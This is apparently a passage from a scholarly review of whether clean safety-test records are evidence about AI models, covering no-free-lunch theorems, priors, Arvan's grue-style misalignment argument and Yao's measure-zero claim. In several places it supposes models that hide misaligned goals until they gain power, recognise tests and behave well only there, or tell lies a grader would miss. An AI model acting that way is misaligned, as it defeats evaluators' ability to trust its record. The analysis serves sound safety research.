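With 1,000,000 inputs and 10 failures, if every placement of the failures is equally likely, finding the first one takes an average of 1,000,001/11, or about 90,909, tests. The average is the same for an ingenious team as for one that works through the inputs alphabetically.

Results vary widely around the average. A team that stops after 10,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures, because each of the ten failures has a 99 percent chance of being among the untested inputs and 0.99^10 is about 0.90. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure requires roughly 259,000 tests.

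*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves bounds for a related problem, in which a model becomes unsafe only in a context that tests rarely reach. If ε is the chance that one test reaches this context, m tests reach it mε times on average. When mε is no more than about 1, any evaluator will substantially misjudge the risk of some models, even if it chooses tests adaptively. Ten failures in a million inputs correspond to an ε of 1/100,000, so mε reaches 1 after 100,000 randomly chosen tests, close to the 90,909 above. These bounds describe the worst case rather than an average over all models.

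The red-teaming version depends on failures being arranged at random, and a team that knows something about where they are can do much better. If all ten failures are among 10,000 inputs that the team can identify in advance, it needs only 10,001/11, or about 909 tests. If none of them are there, the team wastes 10,000 tests and then needs about 90,000 more. Compared with having no idea where the failures are, a correct guess saves about 90,000 tests and a completely wrong one adds about 9,000.

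Red teaming is easy under the uniform prior, because the prior implies that about half of all inputs are unsafe. With 500,000 failures among a million inputs, the formula gives an average of two tests to find one. Failures are hard to find only when they are rare, and someone who believes they are rare does not hold the uniform prior.

### Arvan's argument from infinitely many functions

In the theorems, equal weighting leaves even odds that the model behaves well on any untested input. The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches the stronger conclusion that a model is probably misaligned whatever its record. He argues this in a 2024 *AI & Society* paper, which PhilPapers lists under a title that begins "'Interpretability' and 'alignment' are fool's errands". He restated the argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific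 American.

1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to infer what a model has learned from observations of its outputs and internal activity.
2. Users can send a model an unlimited variety of prompts and place it in an unlimited variety of situations, so the number of functions it might have learned is in effect infinite.
3. Observations cover only a tiny part of these situations. No safety test has shown what a model does with real power over humanity, for example, because no model has had it.
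4. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them equally well.
5. Misalignment is therefore always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

In Arvan's example for the fourth step, one function is to tell humans the truth. Another is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie in pursuit of its own goals. All data from before that date fit both functions, and changing the date produces any number of other misaligned functions. The example comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain time and blue if examined later. Every emerald examined before that time and found to be green is therefore also grue.

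The first four steps concern which functions fit the evidence. In the fifth, Arvan moves from counting functions to assigning them probabilities, which requires a weighting that the count does not supply. There are also infinitely many harmless variations. For every function that switches from truth to lies on some date, another switches from long truthful answers to short truthful answers on the same date. As Arvan himself writes, infinitely many aligned and misaligned goals fit the same test data, so counting them does not show which kind is more probable.

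An evaluator can't give every function on an endless list the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite, not 1. Some functions must therefore get more weight than others, and the result depends on which. Suppose an evaluator gives probability 1/2 to "always tells the truth", 1/4 to "starts lying in year 1", 1/8 to "starts lying in year 2", and so on. After ten honest years, infinitely many of the lying functions still fit the evidence, but their combined probability is 1/1025, and "always tells the truth" has the rest. A more suspicious evaluator would start from different weights and might end up far less reassured, even though the same functions would remain.

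Equal weights become possible if the list is cut off at some distant date. Suppose it contains "never lies" and a thousand functions that start lying in years 1 to 1,000, one for each year, and each has a probability of 1/1001. The model will then almost certainly lie eventually, as Arvan concludes. But the chance that it starts next year is only 1 in 1,001, whereas the uniform prior over safety functions puts the chance of unsafe behavior on any new input at one half. Equal weights on this list therefore support the claim that the model is probably misaligned somewhere, but not the claim that it is probably unsafe on the next input.

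Arvan's point about tests is more convincing when he ties the switch in behavior to an event that no test can reproduce. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds to "always honest" and "honest until it has real power over humanity". Tests run before the model has such power cannot change these odds, because both functions predict the same results. The argument needs only these two functions, not an infinite list. But the even odds came from the evaluator's prior suspicion, and the tests have shown neither that the model is misaligned nor that it is aligned.

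Arvan argues that models learn to reason strategically, and that hiding misaligned goals is the best way to achieve them. If models were misaligned, he writes, we would probably find out only after they had hidden it for long enough to cause harm. This argument gives evaluators a reason to discount clean records, but they cannot infer from it how often training produces misaligned models.

### The claim that safe models have measure zero

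*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a similar argument with geometry instead of an infinite list. A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network with two parameters corresponds to a point on a plane, and a network with a million parameters to a point in a space of a million dimensions. A network is robustly safe here if it stays safe on every input and on all slightly altered versions of that input. Yao claims that the points for robustly safe networks have *measure zero*, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line has no area. Someone who picked parameters at random would then have no chance of getting a robustly safe network.

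Yao's proof concerns ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative. It defines a safety margin, states that this margin changes continuously with the parameters, and counts a network as robustly safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao then argues that an arbitrarily small change of parameters can always push the margin below ε. This is possible if the margin is exactly ε, but not if it is larger. If the margin is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 0.1, so the network is surrounded by a region of robustly safe networks that has volume.

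A network with one unit is a counterexample. The unit outputs wx + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and an output is unsafe if it exceeds 1. Suppose the inputs x run from 0 to 1, and robustness requires safe outputs for every x from −0.1 to 1.1. If w and b are both between −0.4 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.84. These safe parameters fill a square with an area of 0.64.

Yao's own simulation doesn't fit the claim well either. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below 1 percent. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if such policies formed a set of measure zero, the simulation would almost certainly have found none. The result doesn't directly refute the theorem, because the simulation uses a looser standard than robust safety.

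A separate theorem in the same paper relies on counting. If a policy gives a yes-or-no output for every combination of m yes-or-no features, there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. If only one of them is safe, the safe share is 1 in 65,536 for four features and about 1 in 4.3 billion for five. The arithmetic is correct, and it matches the 256 safety functions for prompts with three features, one of which makes every prompt safe. But the share is the probability of getting a safe model only if every policy is equally likely, and developers do not choose models at random.

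Yao also uses the weighting in a theorem about learning, which assumes a prior that gives perfectly safe policies a total probability of zero. No finite amount of data can then raise that probability, but only because the prior had already ruled out perfect safety. Yao justifies the zero mainly by the measure-zero theorem, whose proof is faulty, and by the count, which gives a share that is tiny but not zero.

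One of Yao's results, which needs no weighting, is that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes all of them and is catastrophically unsafe on another input. This is true, but it does not show how likely such a policy is. Yao replies that the worst case is the right standard for advanced AI because capable systems search for edge cases and one failure could be catastrophic. The stakes may justify requiring more evidence before deployment, but they do not make a hidden failure more likely.

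### Gravity, bridges and simplicity

If counting the functions that fit the data were enough, it would also undermine beliefs that nobody seriously doubts. Gravity has worked every year so far, which is consistent with its stopping next year, stopping in any later year, or continuing forever. Only one of these infinitely many theories has it continue forever, so by the reasoning of Arvan's fifth step, gravity will almost certainly fail at some point. Likewise, a bridge's record of carrying traffic for fifty years is consistent with its collapsing next Tuesday.

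Arvan's proposed remedy has the same problem. He suggests controlling AI the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad. But there are also infinitely many functions that describe an AI responding to deterrence until some date and ignoring it afterwards. Anyone who expects deterrence to work next year is extrapolating from past cases, just as a safety evaluator does.

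The usual reply is that simplicity is a fair guide to nature but not to trained models. Physicists prefer a theory whose laws don't change on some future date because simple laws have worked well for them. But a learning algorithm can have complicated side effects that nobody intended, so a model may contain an exception that no simple description of its behavior would include.

The contrast is reasonable, because training could build a hidden switch into a model and nothing comparable is known to have shaped gravity. But Arvan also concedes that the number of rival theories does not settle how probable they are, since for gravity simplicity outweighs an infinite number of them. The same must then hold for models. If evaluators cannot assume that training favors simple functions, they are uncertain how it weights the alternatives. To conclude that misalignment is far more probable, Arvan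 would need evidence that training tends to produce functions with harmful switches. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly real training favors simple functions.

A better reply is that engineers know why a bridge stands. Yao argues similarly that bridge builders list every credible way a structure can fail before they build it, while nobody can do this for an AI system in an open world. Knowing how a system works can add a lot to testing, as it did for computer chips. In 1994 Intel recalled Pentium processors, at a cost of $475 million, because they divided certain rare pairs of numbers incorrectly. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to test, so Intel turned to mathematical proofs about the circuits. Evaluators who see only a model's outputs have no comparable account of how it works.

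This is a good reason to trust a clean record less for a model than for a bridge, but it doesn't justify weighting all possibilities equally. Bridge builders also weight possibilities unequally. They list credible failures rather than all conceivable ones, and they leave out "hold until next Tuesday" because nothing in steel or concrete would cause it. They can defend their weights with physics and long experience.

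A preference for simple functions would not be enough for evaluators, because a simple function can also be unsafe. "Tell the truth" and "say whatever the grader will approve" are both short rules that don't change after a set date. They agree on every test in which the grader catches all lies, but differ when the model can tell a lie that the grader would miss.

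## What the uniform prior assumes

The averaging theorems give every safety function equal weight. This uniform prior is a detailed claim about the model, even though it looks like assuming nothing. It treats the verdicts on different inputs as independent, so an evaluator who holds it has assumed before the first test that no result will be informative about untested inputs.

### A separate coin toss for every input

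Let there be N possible inputs, so that each of the 2^N safety functions has probability 1/2^N. Pick any m inputs and write down any list of verdicts for them. Exactly 2^(N−m) functions agree with the list, so its probability is

2^(N−m) / 2^N = (1/2)^m.

This is also the probability that m tosses of a fair coin produce a given list of heads and tails. Since the two probabilities match for every choice of inputs and every list, the verdicts are independent and each is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Conversely, if each verdict comes from a separate fair coin toss, every safety function has probability 1/2^N.

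Independence is a much stronger assumption than not knowing whether a model is safe. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds to "safe on every input" and "unsafe on every input". Each input then has a one-half chance of being unsafe, just as under the uniform prior, but testing one input reveals whether the model is safe on all the others. Under the uniform prior, the same test gives no information about the other inputs.

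The point is much older than the theorems. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, the mathematician George Boole considered a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. Somebody draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back. Boole wrote in 1854 that past experience "does not in this case affect future experience". This is exactly true for balls nobody has drawn yet, but slightly too strong for the next draw, because the same ball may come up again. With 100 balls in the bag, a black first ball raises the chance of a black second ball from 0.5 to 0.505.

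In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. One of the functions he considered, c† (read "c-dagger"), starts from equal weights for all complete descriptions of the world. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, a set of lecture slides, writes the consequence as

P(next case is F | k of the first n cases were F) = 1/2, for every k and n.

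With c†, an evaluator makes the same forecast after 120 safe results out of 120 as after 0 out of 120. Carnap rejected the function because using it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". He preferred one that gives equal weight to each possible number of F cases and divides that weight equally among the arrangements with that number.

In their 1995 reply to Schaffer, Rao, Gordon and Spears found that his conservation law depends on the same assumption. They described the world it assumes as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

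In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2017), Schurz calls the theorem a radicalized version of Hume's skepticism. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report his analysis of what a uniform prior implies for endless sequences of zeros and ones. With probability 1, the share of ones approaches one half and no computer program can generate the sequence. No program can generate it because programs can be listed one after another, each generates at most one sequence, and each single sequence has probability zero. A program can generate "safe" repeated forever, so the prior rules that sequence out with probability 1. Schurz concludes that people who adopt this prior are strongly biased, since they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

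### Equal weights depend on the list

Someone with no reason to favor any possibility still has to choose how to weight them, because the same possibilities can be listed in several ways, and weights that are equal on one list are unequal on another.

Under a uniform prior, the probability that the model is safe on all eight prompts depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list contains the 256 safety functions, the probability is 1/256. If it contains the possible numbers of unsafe prompts, from zero to eight, the probability is 1/9. If it contains only "safe on all eight" and "unsafe on at least one", the probability is 1/2. Each list is complete, and none of its entries overlap.

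The safety functions are the most detailed list of possibilities only if the evaluator records just two verdicts, so their level of detail doesn't justify weighting them equally. Suppose the evaluator instead records four verdicts, "safe", "deceptive", "sabotaging" and "harmful in another way", and gives equal weight to all functions with these labels. By the counting result, each label then has probability 1/4 at every untested input, so the chance of unsafe behavior rises from one half to three quarters, even though the model and the test results haven't changed.

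For failure rates, too, what counts as a uniform prior depends on the scale. An evaluator who spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1 assigns a 1 percent probability to rates below 1 percent. One who spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million up to 1, assigns those rates a probability of two thirds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians have long given up the idea that logic requires a uniform prior for somebody who knows nothing.

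### What somebody with this prior should expect to see

The uniform prior treats whether a model behaves unsafely on each input as an independent fair coin toss. With a million inputs, the expected number of unsafe ones is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so the probability that the unsafe share lies between 49.8 and 50.2 percent is above 99.99 percent. For the 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the share is 0.5 × 10^−250. An evaluator who adopts this prior is therefore assuming knowledge of the model's overall failure rate to almost 250 decimal places, which is incompatible with knowing nothing about the model.

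If n different inputs each have an independent one-half chance of being unsafe, all n are safe with probability 2^−n, so clean records should be extremely rare. This probability is about one in a thousand for 10 tests, one in a billion for 30, and one in 1.3 × 10^36 for 120.

In debates about safety testing, people usually invoke the uniform prior after a system has passed its tests, to argue that the clean record is no evidence of safety. They rarely mention that anyone who held this prior before testing should have put the odds against 30 clean results at about a billion to one.

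### Why random sampling still works

Guarantees for random samples hold for every safety function, so they also hold under the uniform prior. This is consistent with the claim that a clean record is uninformative under that prior, although the two appear to conflict.

Suppose an evaluator draws 60 prompts at random from a very large set. If the model responds safely to all 60, the evaluator declares that it is unsafe on less than 5 percent of the set, and otherwise declares nothing. For a model that is unsafe on 5 percent or more, the chance of 60 safe responses is at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. The chance of a false declaration is therefore at most about 4.6 percent for any model.

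This remains true under the uniform prior. Nearly every model is then unsafe on about half the prompts, so the evaluator gets 60 safe results about once in 10^18 evaluations. The declaration is then almost certainly false, but false declarations still occur in far fewer than 4.6 percent of evaluations because evaluators make almost no declarations. The guarantee limits how often evaluators make a false declaration, not the share of declarations that are false, which depends on how common safe models are.

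Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve a harder version of the conflict in an appendix. Suppose an evaluator writes down a finite number of candidate forecasts, each with a verdict for every prompt, and after the tests picks the one with the fewest errors. Learning theorists call this *empirical risk minimization*. With F candidates and n randomly drawn prompts, the expected error of the chosen forecast over all prompts exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

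√(ln F / 2n).

By the same mathematics, picking the forecast with the most errors gives one within this distance of the worst candidate. With 1,000 candidates and a million prompts, the distance is about 0.0019. This result doesn't depend on a prior, but Wolpert's theorem implies that, under the uniform prior, both procedures are wrong on half of the untested prompts.

The guarantee covers all prompts and Wolpert's theorem covers only the untested ones, but this does not explain the apparent conflict between the two results. Roos and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the expected error on all prompts and the expected error on untested prompts. If m yes-or-no features describe a prompt and all 2^m combinations are equally likely, n tested prompts cover at most a share n·2^−m of them, and the two expected errors can differ by no more than that share. With 40 features and a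 million tested prompts, the difference is less than one in a million.

Both procedures must therefore have an error of about one half, although the first has an error close to the best candidate's and the second close to the worst's. So the best and worst candidates must have nearly equal errors. In the example, the expected error of the best is at least 0.498 and that of the worst at most 0.502. This holds for any thousand forecasts the evaluator might have written down, including "safe everywhere" and "unsafe everywhere". Sampling does identify the best candidate or one almost as good, but under the uniform prior even the best candidate is barely better than guessing.

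Wolpert points out that, for some safety functions, picking the worst-scoring forecast beats picking the best-scoring one. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that when the sample is large enough for the guarantee to be tight, all the candidates must be close to one half on such a function, so the perverse method wins by very little. When some candidate is much better than guessing, picking the best-scoring forecast finds it or one nearly as good.

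### A doubt of one in 10^30

Wolpert is right that an evaluator needs a prior to predict how a particular model will behave after a clean record. But that prior can divide its probability among more than one hypothesis. Suppose the evaluator is almost certain of the uniform prior and gives an alternative a probability of 10^−30, roughly the chance of correctly guessing a hundred coin tosses in a row. Under the alternative, the model has a single unknown failure rate r that applies to every prompt. All values of r from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the verdicts are independent once r is fixed.

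If the failure rate is r, the chance of n clean tests on different prompts is (1 − r)^n. Averaging over all rates gives

∫₀¹ (1 − r)^n dr = 1/(n + 1).

Under the uniform prior the chance is 2^−n. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the shared rate after n clean tests are the starting odds times the ratio of these two chances:

10^−30 × 2^n / (n + 1).

| Clean tests | Odds, shared rate against uniform prior | Chance that the next untested prompt is unsafe |
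|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10^30 | 50% |
| 50 | 1 to 4.5 × 10^16 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 to 80 | 49% |
| 107 | 1.5 to 1 | 21% |
| 110 | 12 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 120 | 11,000 to 1 | 0.8% |

The forecast barely moves for the first hundred tests, then falls from about one half to under 1 percent over the next twenty. Every clean test nearly doubles the odds of a shared rate, so a smaller starting weight only delays the change. With a starting weight of 10^−100 instead of 10^−30, the shared rate becomes the more probable hypothesis after 341 clean tests. Only a weight of exactly zero prevents the change, and an evaluator who assigns it rules out in advance any possibility that results on different prompts are related.

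The alternative isn't biased toward safety. After 120 unsafe results, the odds would again be 11,000 to 1 for a shared rate, and the evaluator would expect the next result to be unsafe too. After 60 safe and 60 unsafe results, the odds would shift toward the uniform prior by a factor of about nine, because that prior makes a roughly even split likely.

The calculation compares only two hypotheses, however. A third is that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only in them. A clean record is certain under this hypothesis but has a probability of 1/121 under the shared rate, so an evaluator needs grounds other than the record to prefer the shared rate.

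### A rate without a map

The shared-rate alternative makes tests informative, but it is also exchangeable, so under it a red team's carefully targeted search is on average no better than a random one.

Suppose a model has failed on 10 of 50 prompts about breaking into computer networks and on none of 50 prompts about cooking. If the evaluator assumes that both topics share a single failure rate, the chance that the model will fail on the next prompt is (10 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 11 percent, for either topic. This assumption lets the evaluator estimate how often the model fails overall, but not how the rate differs between topics.

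Any actual red team would try more network prompts, and the evaluator could justify this by giving each topic its own unknown failure rate. The chance of failure is then 11/52, about 21 percent, on the next network prompt and 1/52, about 2 percent, on the next cooking prompt. This prior is no longer exchangeable, because swapping the results of a network prompt and a cooking prompt changes the probability of the record. But if the topics' rates are independent, a hundred tests on these two topics leave the chance of failure on a third, untested topic at one half.

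A red team's choice of targets therefore depends on an assumption about which prompts are similar, and the team cannot derive that assumption just by rejecting the uniform prior.

### Wolpert's defense

Wolpert has several times answered the charge that his theorems assume a random universe, including at length in his 2020 chapter. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), a reply to a book by Schurz, he denies considering the uniform prior true of the world or a good description of ignorance. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool for comparing methods, and he says that reading it as an assumption about what anyone should believe is a "category error".

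What he thinks the tool brings out is a formula for how well any method performs:

expected performance = Σ_f P(f) × (performance on f).

A method's overall performance is its performance on each function f, weighted by the probability P(f) of that function occurring in the world. Changing the method changes its performance on each function but not the probabilities, so a method does well only if it performs best on the functions that are actually probable. In safety testing, forecasting "safe" after a clean record works if most models with clean records are also safe elsewhere, and the choice of forecasting rule cannot affect whether they are.

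Wolpert concludes from this that showing the real distribution is nonuniform does not by itself favor any method, a point critics often miss. Critics also have to specify which nonuniform prior they mean, because a prior that favors models whose behavior reverses outside the test set is also nonuniform, and under it the best forecast after a clean record is "unsafe".

Wolpert then averages over priors. For eight prompts, a prior is a list of 256 probabilities that add up to 1. If we average all such lists with equal weight, every function has an average probability of 1/256, because the average treats all functions alike. Two methods that tie under the uniform prior therefore also tie on average over all priors, and a method that does better than another under some priors must do correspondingly worse under others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert concluded in 1996 that the uniform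 prior is the average case rather than a pathological one.

One of his examples, slightly simplified, starts from a prior that allows only two models, one always safe and one always unsafe. An evaluator who forecasts the more common verdict in the record is always right, and one who forecasts the less common verdict is always wrong. The theorem implies that other priors compensate for this, so that under them the second evaluator does better than chance and the first does worse. One such prior allows only models that behave one way on the tested prompts and the opposite way on the rest.

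Wolpert holds that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm". Unless users can show that their method beats guessing under the true prior, they have no formal justification for using it.

### Who has to justify what

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors only moves the problem, because we would then have to justify counting all priors equally instead of all safety functions. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, similarly objects that a uniform average over priors is itself a uniform prior, one level up, and again gives the safety functions equal probabilities.

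Schurz illustrates this with an event whose chance p could be anything from 0 to 1. If all values are equally likely, the expected probability of a single event is one half. But if the same p governs a series of events, the uniform weighting of p is the shared-rate alternative again, and after 120 clean tests the chance that the next result is unsafe is only 1 in 122. The choice of average over priors therefore matters as much as the choice of prior. The conclusion is right about Wolpert's average, which runs over weightings of complete safety functions, but the example does not establish it.

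If the uniform average is only a tool, it gives no probability for any untested input. It shows that logic alone cannot justify extrapolating from a clean record. Wolpert wrote something close to this in 1992, when he said that nobody can rule out a maximally random universe by pure reasoning. To conclude that a clean record is worthless as evidence, one must adopt the uniform prior as a belief about the model. One must then defend its assumption that the model's behavior on each input is like a coin toss, and Wolpert does not offer to defend that assumption.

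Sterkenburg and Grünwald think earlier critics conceded too much about the burden of proof. Rao, Gordon and Spears conjectured that our world has strong regularities. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost wrote in 2005 that machine learning rests on a "weak assumption" that learning problems come from a nonuniform distribution. Wolpert agrees that the real distribution is nonuniform but asks for a formal justification of that belief, and critics who accept this demand cannot find one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would instead ask Wolpert to justify weighting all situations equally, or even assigning them probabilities at all.

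Sterkenburg and Grünwald also ask what the prior's probabilities would mean. If the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief, the uniform prior is one choice among many. If they are physical chances, as some of Wolpert's remarks suggest, Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to think that any such distribution governs the universe, let alone a uniform one.

Probabilities are easier to interpret for trained models than for the universe as a whole. Developers start training from random parameters and present examples in a random order, so a fixed training procedure produces some safety functions more often than others. Researchers can study that distribution by training many models, which makes part of the dispute empirical, though only for training procedures like those studied.

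An evaluator who infers from a clean test record that a model is safe outside the tests has to state the assumption behind that inference, and so does a critic who infers that the record is worthless.

### Learning from earlier models

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience, the natural support for such an assumption, cannot be its ultimate justification. An appeal to experience might be that earlier models with clean records mostly behaved well after release, so perhaps the next one will too. Their corollary, "Meta-No Free Lunch", applies the counting result to whole sequences of problems. If all sequences have equal weight, the earlier functions in a sequence give no information about the next one.

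They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its output equals that number. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all survivors give the correct output for these three. If the original population contained every function equally often, 1 in 19 of these survivors survives a new number on the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. If functions that a simple circuit can compute were more common at the start, a larger share survives. Selection can build on a bias in the initial population but cannot create one if the population starts out uniform.

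Like the original theorem, the corollary depends on how one distributes the equal weights. Suppose an evaluator regards models as independent draws from one unknown distribution over the 256 safety functions for eight prompts, and treats all such distributions as equally likely. This is Wolpert's average over priors, applied to a series of models. It permits no learning about the untested prompts of the first model. But after a hundred models that were safe on all eight prompts, the chance that the next one is too is

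(100 + 1) / (100 + 256) = 101/356,

or about 28 percent. With equal weights on sequences it would still be 1/256, or 0.4 percent. The chance that the next model is unsafe on any particular prompt falls from 50 to 36 percent, before anyone has tested it.

Experience with earlier models can therefore provide substantial evidence, provided the evaluator already assumes that the models have a common source. The corollary shows that the record of earlier models cannot supply this assumption.

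Ebtekar and colleagues propose their own prior, which favors functions that short programs can compute given all the available information. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. No computer can carry out the ideal version, and they concede that a program's length depends on the programming language. Their proposal gives an evaluator a reason to expect patterns in a model's behavior, but those patterns may not be safe.

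### Following the methods that have worked

Schurz looks for a justification that needs no prior. He argues for *meta-induction*, without trying to show that learning from experience will succeed. Meta-induction means tracking how well the available prediction methods have done and basing one's own predictions on theirs, with more weight on the more successful ones. Computer scientists study such strategies as "online learning under expert advice".

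A forecaster who always copies the method with the best record so far can do much worse than either method. Suppose the first of two methods is wrong only in odd-numbered rounds and the second only in even-numbered rounds, and the forecaster chooses the first whenever they are tied. The forecaster will be wrong in every round, even though each method is right half the time.

Weighted averages of the methods' predictions avoid this. If forecasts can be fractions and the penalty is their distance from the truth, the total penalty of one common version over T rounds exceeds that of the best of K methods by at most √(T ln K / 2). For ten methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, or about 0.01 per round. The bound holds for every possible sequence of events and requires no assumption about how probable each sequence is.

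Schurz and Wolpert agree that this does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, but they explain it differently. Schurz notes that in the long run the uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which his weighted method beats inferior ones. These sequences are uncountably many and are the only ones on which an intelligent method has any chance, but they contribute nothing to the average. He accepts that in the short run meta-induction does slightly worse than the best method, but argues that it achieves high success where events are regular and avoids heavy losses where they are not.

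Wolpert calls meta-induction a real but limited free lunch. Under the theorems, two methods have the same average performance, but one can still win by a lot on a few functions and lose by a little on many others. He calls such differences "head-to-head" distinctions and argues that under standard Bayesian decision theory they give no reason to prefer one method to another. He therefore rejects Schurz's claim to have solved Hume's problem. He also considers meta-induction's guarantees weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and do not switch after every new observation.

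Wolpert also objects to the uniform prior over frequencies that he takes Schurz to recommend, which amounts to the shared-rate alternative. He argues that all of statistical physics relies on a uniform distribution over patterns. For example, physicists treat every joint arrangement of many tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, as equally probable, and thousands of experiments support this assumption. Schurz answers that he recommends no particular prior, and that people who do use frequency-uniform priors mean them as degrees of belief rather than physical chances.

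The mixture calculation suggests that an evaluator doesn't need to settle this in advance. Magnets of this kind would give about as many "up" as "down" results, and that record would shift the odds toward the hypothesis of independent coin tosses. A long clean record shifts the odds away from that hypothesis.

Another dispute is about which methods the guarantee covers. Wolpert notes that for any meta-inductive method, there are priors under which that method fails and its exact opposite succeeds. Schurz replies that the guarantee applies only to methods whose predictions the forecaster can see. If these include the opposite method, then wherever that method is best, the forecaster's success approaches its success. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, contends that this reply is incomplete, because people keep inventing new methods and Schurz needs a notion of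 optimality that still applies as the number of methods grows.

Meta-induction suits some safety decisions better than others because it requires a forecaster to learn the outcome of each round before predicting the next. Someone monitoring a model in use can often learn these outcomes and shift weight toward the forecasts that prove accurate. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model has to forecast its behavior on a huge number of untested inputs at once, with no further feedback. Meta-induction also performs poorly when every available forecast is poor.

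### Assumptions as an explicit input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the debate went wrong by looking for one assumption about the world that would justify all learning. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". In practice, people rely on particular assumptions about the matter at hand, which they can discuss one at a time.

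Sterkenburg and Grünwald find that many standard methods take a second input, where users can state such assumptions. Bayesian updating requires a prior, and empirical risk minimization requires a list of candidates. Without these inputs, neither method gives an answer. The guarantee for empirical risk minimization shows only that the method makes good use of the list, not that the list contains a good candidate.

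They acknowledge that the assumption also needs support, and that this support will rest on further assumptions, so Hume's problem of induction remains. They also admit that the separation between data and assumptions breaks down for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any function, so the list of candidates excludes very little, and the bias lies mostly in how the training algorithm searches through them. That complicates any account of how an AI model learns, but an evaluator reasoning about the model can still keep data and assumptions separate.

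Here is the same record, 120 clean tests on different prompts, with four different second inputs:

| Assumption | What follows from 120 clean tests |
|---|---|
| A separate fair coin decides each prompt | The next untested prompt is unsafe with probability 1/2 |
| One unknown failure rate applies to all prompts, with every rate equally likely | The probability is 1/122 |
| Each topic has its own unknown rate, independent of the others, and all tests were on one topic | The probability is 1/122 for that topic and 1/2 for any other |
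| The evaluator drew the prompts independently and at random from those users send | With 95 percent confidence, the model is unsafe on less than about 2.5 percent of users' prompts |

People can argue about each row without settling the problem of induction. They can check how the evaluator chose the prompts, or whether failures on one topic have accompanied failures on others. The first row is also an assumption, so it is open to the same questions. An evaluator who assumed nothing would leave the second input blank and have no forecast.

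## How real models depart from the uniform prior

A trained language model is a file of numbers, and the size of the file limits how many functions the model could compute. Suppose it has 10^12 parameters and stores each in 16 bits. That makes 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes, so there are 2^(1.6×10^13) possible files of this size. With one program to run the file and one rule for grading the outputs, each file has a single safety function. Some files may share a function, so models of this size have at most

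2^(1.6×10^13)

safety functions between them. For prompts of 100 tokens there are 2^(10^500) conceivable ones. The share that such models can have is therefore at most 2^(1.6×10^13 − 10^500), where the first number in the exponent is negligible next to the second. Someone who holds the uniform prior should be practically certain that the model has a safety function no two-terabyte file could produce. An evaluator who knows the size of the file has to give up that prior before running any tests.

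### Why a limit on size is not enough

A defender of the uniform prior can instead give equal weight only to the functions that a two-terabyte file can compute. In the worst case, each yes-or-no test eliminates no more than half of the remaining functions. If every file computes a different function, singling out one could take 1.6 × 10^13 tests, or about 500,000 years at one test per second.

The theorem can still apply in full to a smaller set of inputs. Suppose models of this size can produce every possible pattern of verdicts on some set of two million prompts, which learning theorists call *shattering* the set. If all patterns have equal weight and an evaluator tests half of the prompts, the counting proof applies as before, and each untested prompt has a one-half chance of being unsafe. A set of s prompts has 2^s patterns, so the size of the file rules out shattered sets of more than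 1.6 × 10^13 prompts, but no test suite comes near that number.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which an image classifier learned to fit pictures with random labels. A network that can do this can also fit sensible labels on the same pictures, so its capacity doesn't explain why it usually learns something sensible. The explanation must be which functions training selects from the many that the network could compute.

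### Simple data and simple networks

In a paper first circulated in 2023, Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data and real networks share a preference for simplicity. They measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million repetitions of "safe" have a very short program, but a million verdicts chosen by coin toss almost never do, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself. Under the uniform prior, the chance that a set of verdicts compresses by 100 bits or more is therefore less than one in 10^29.

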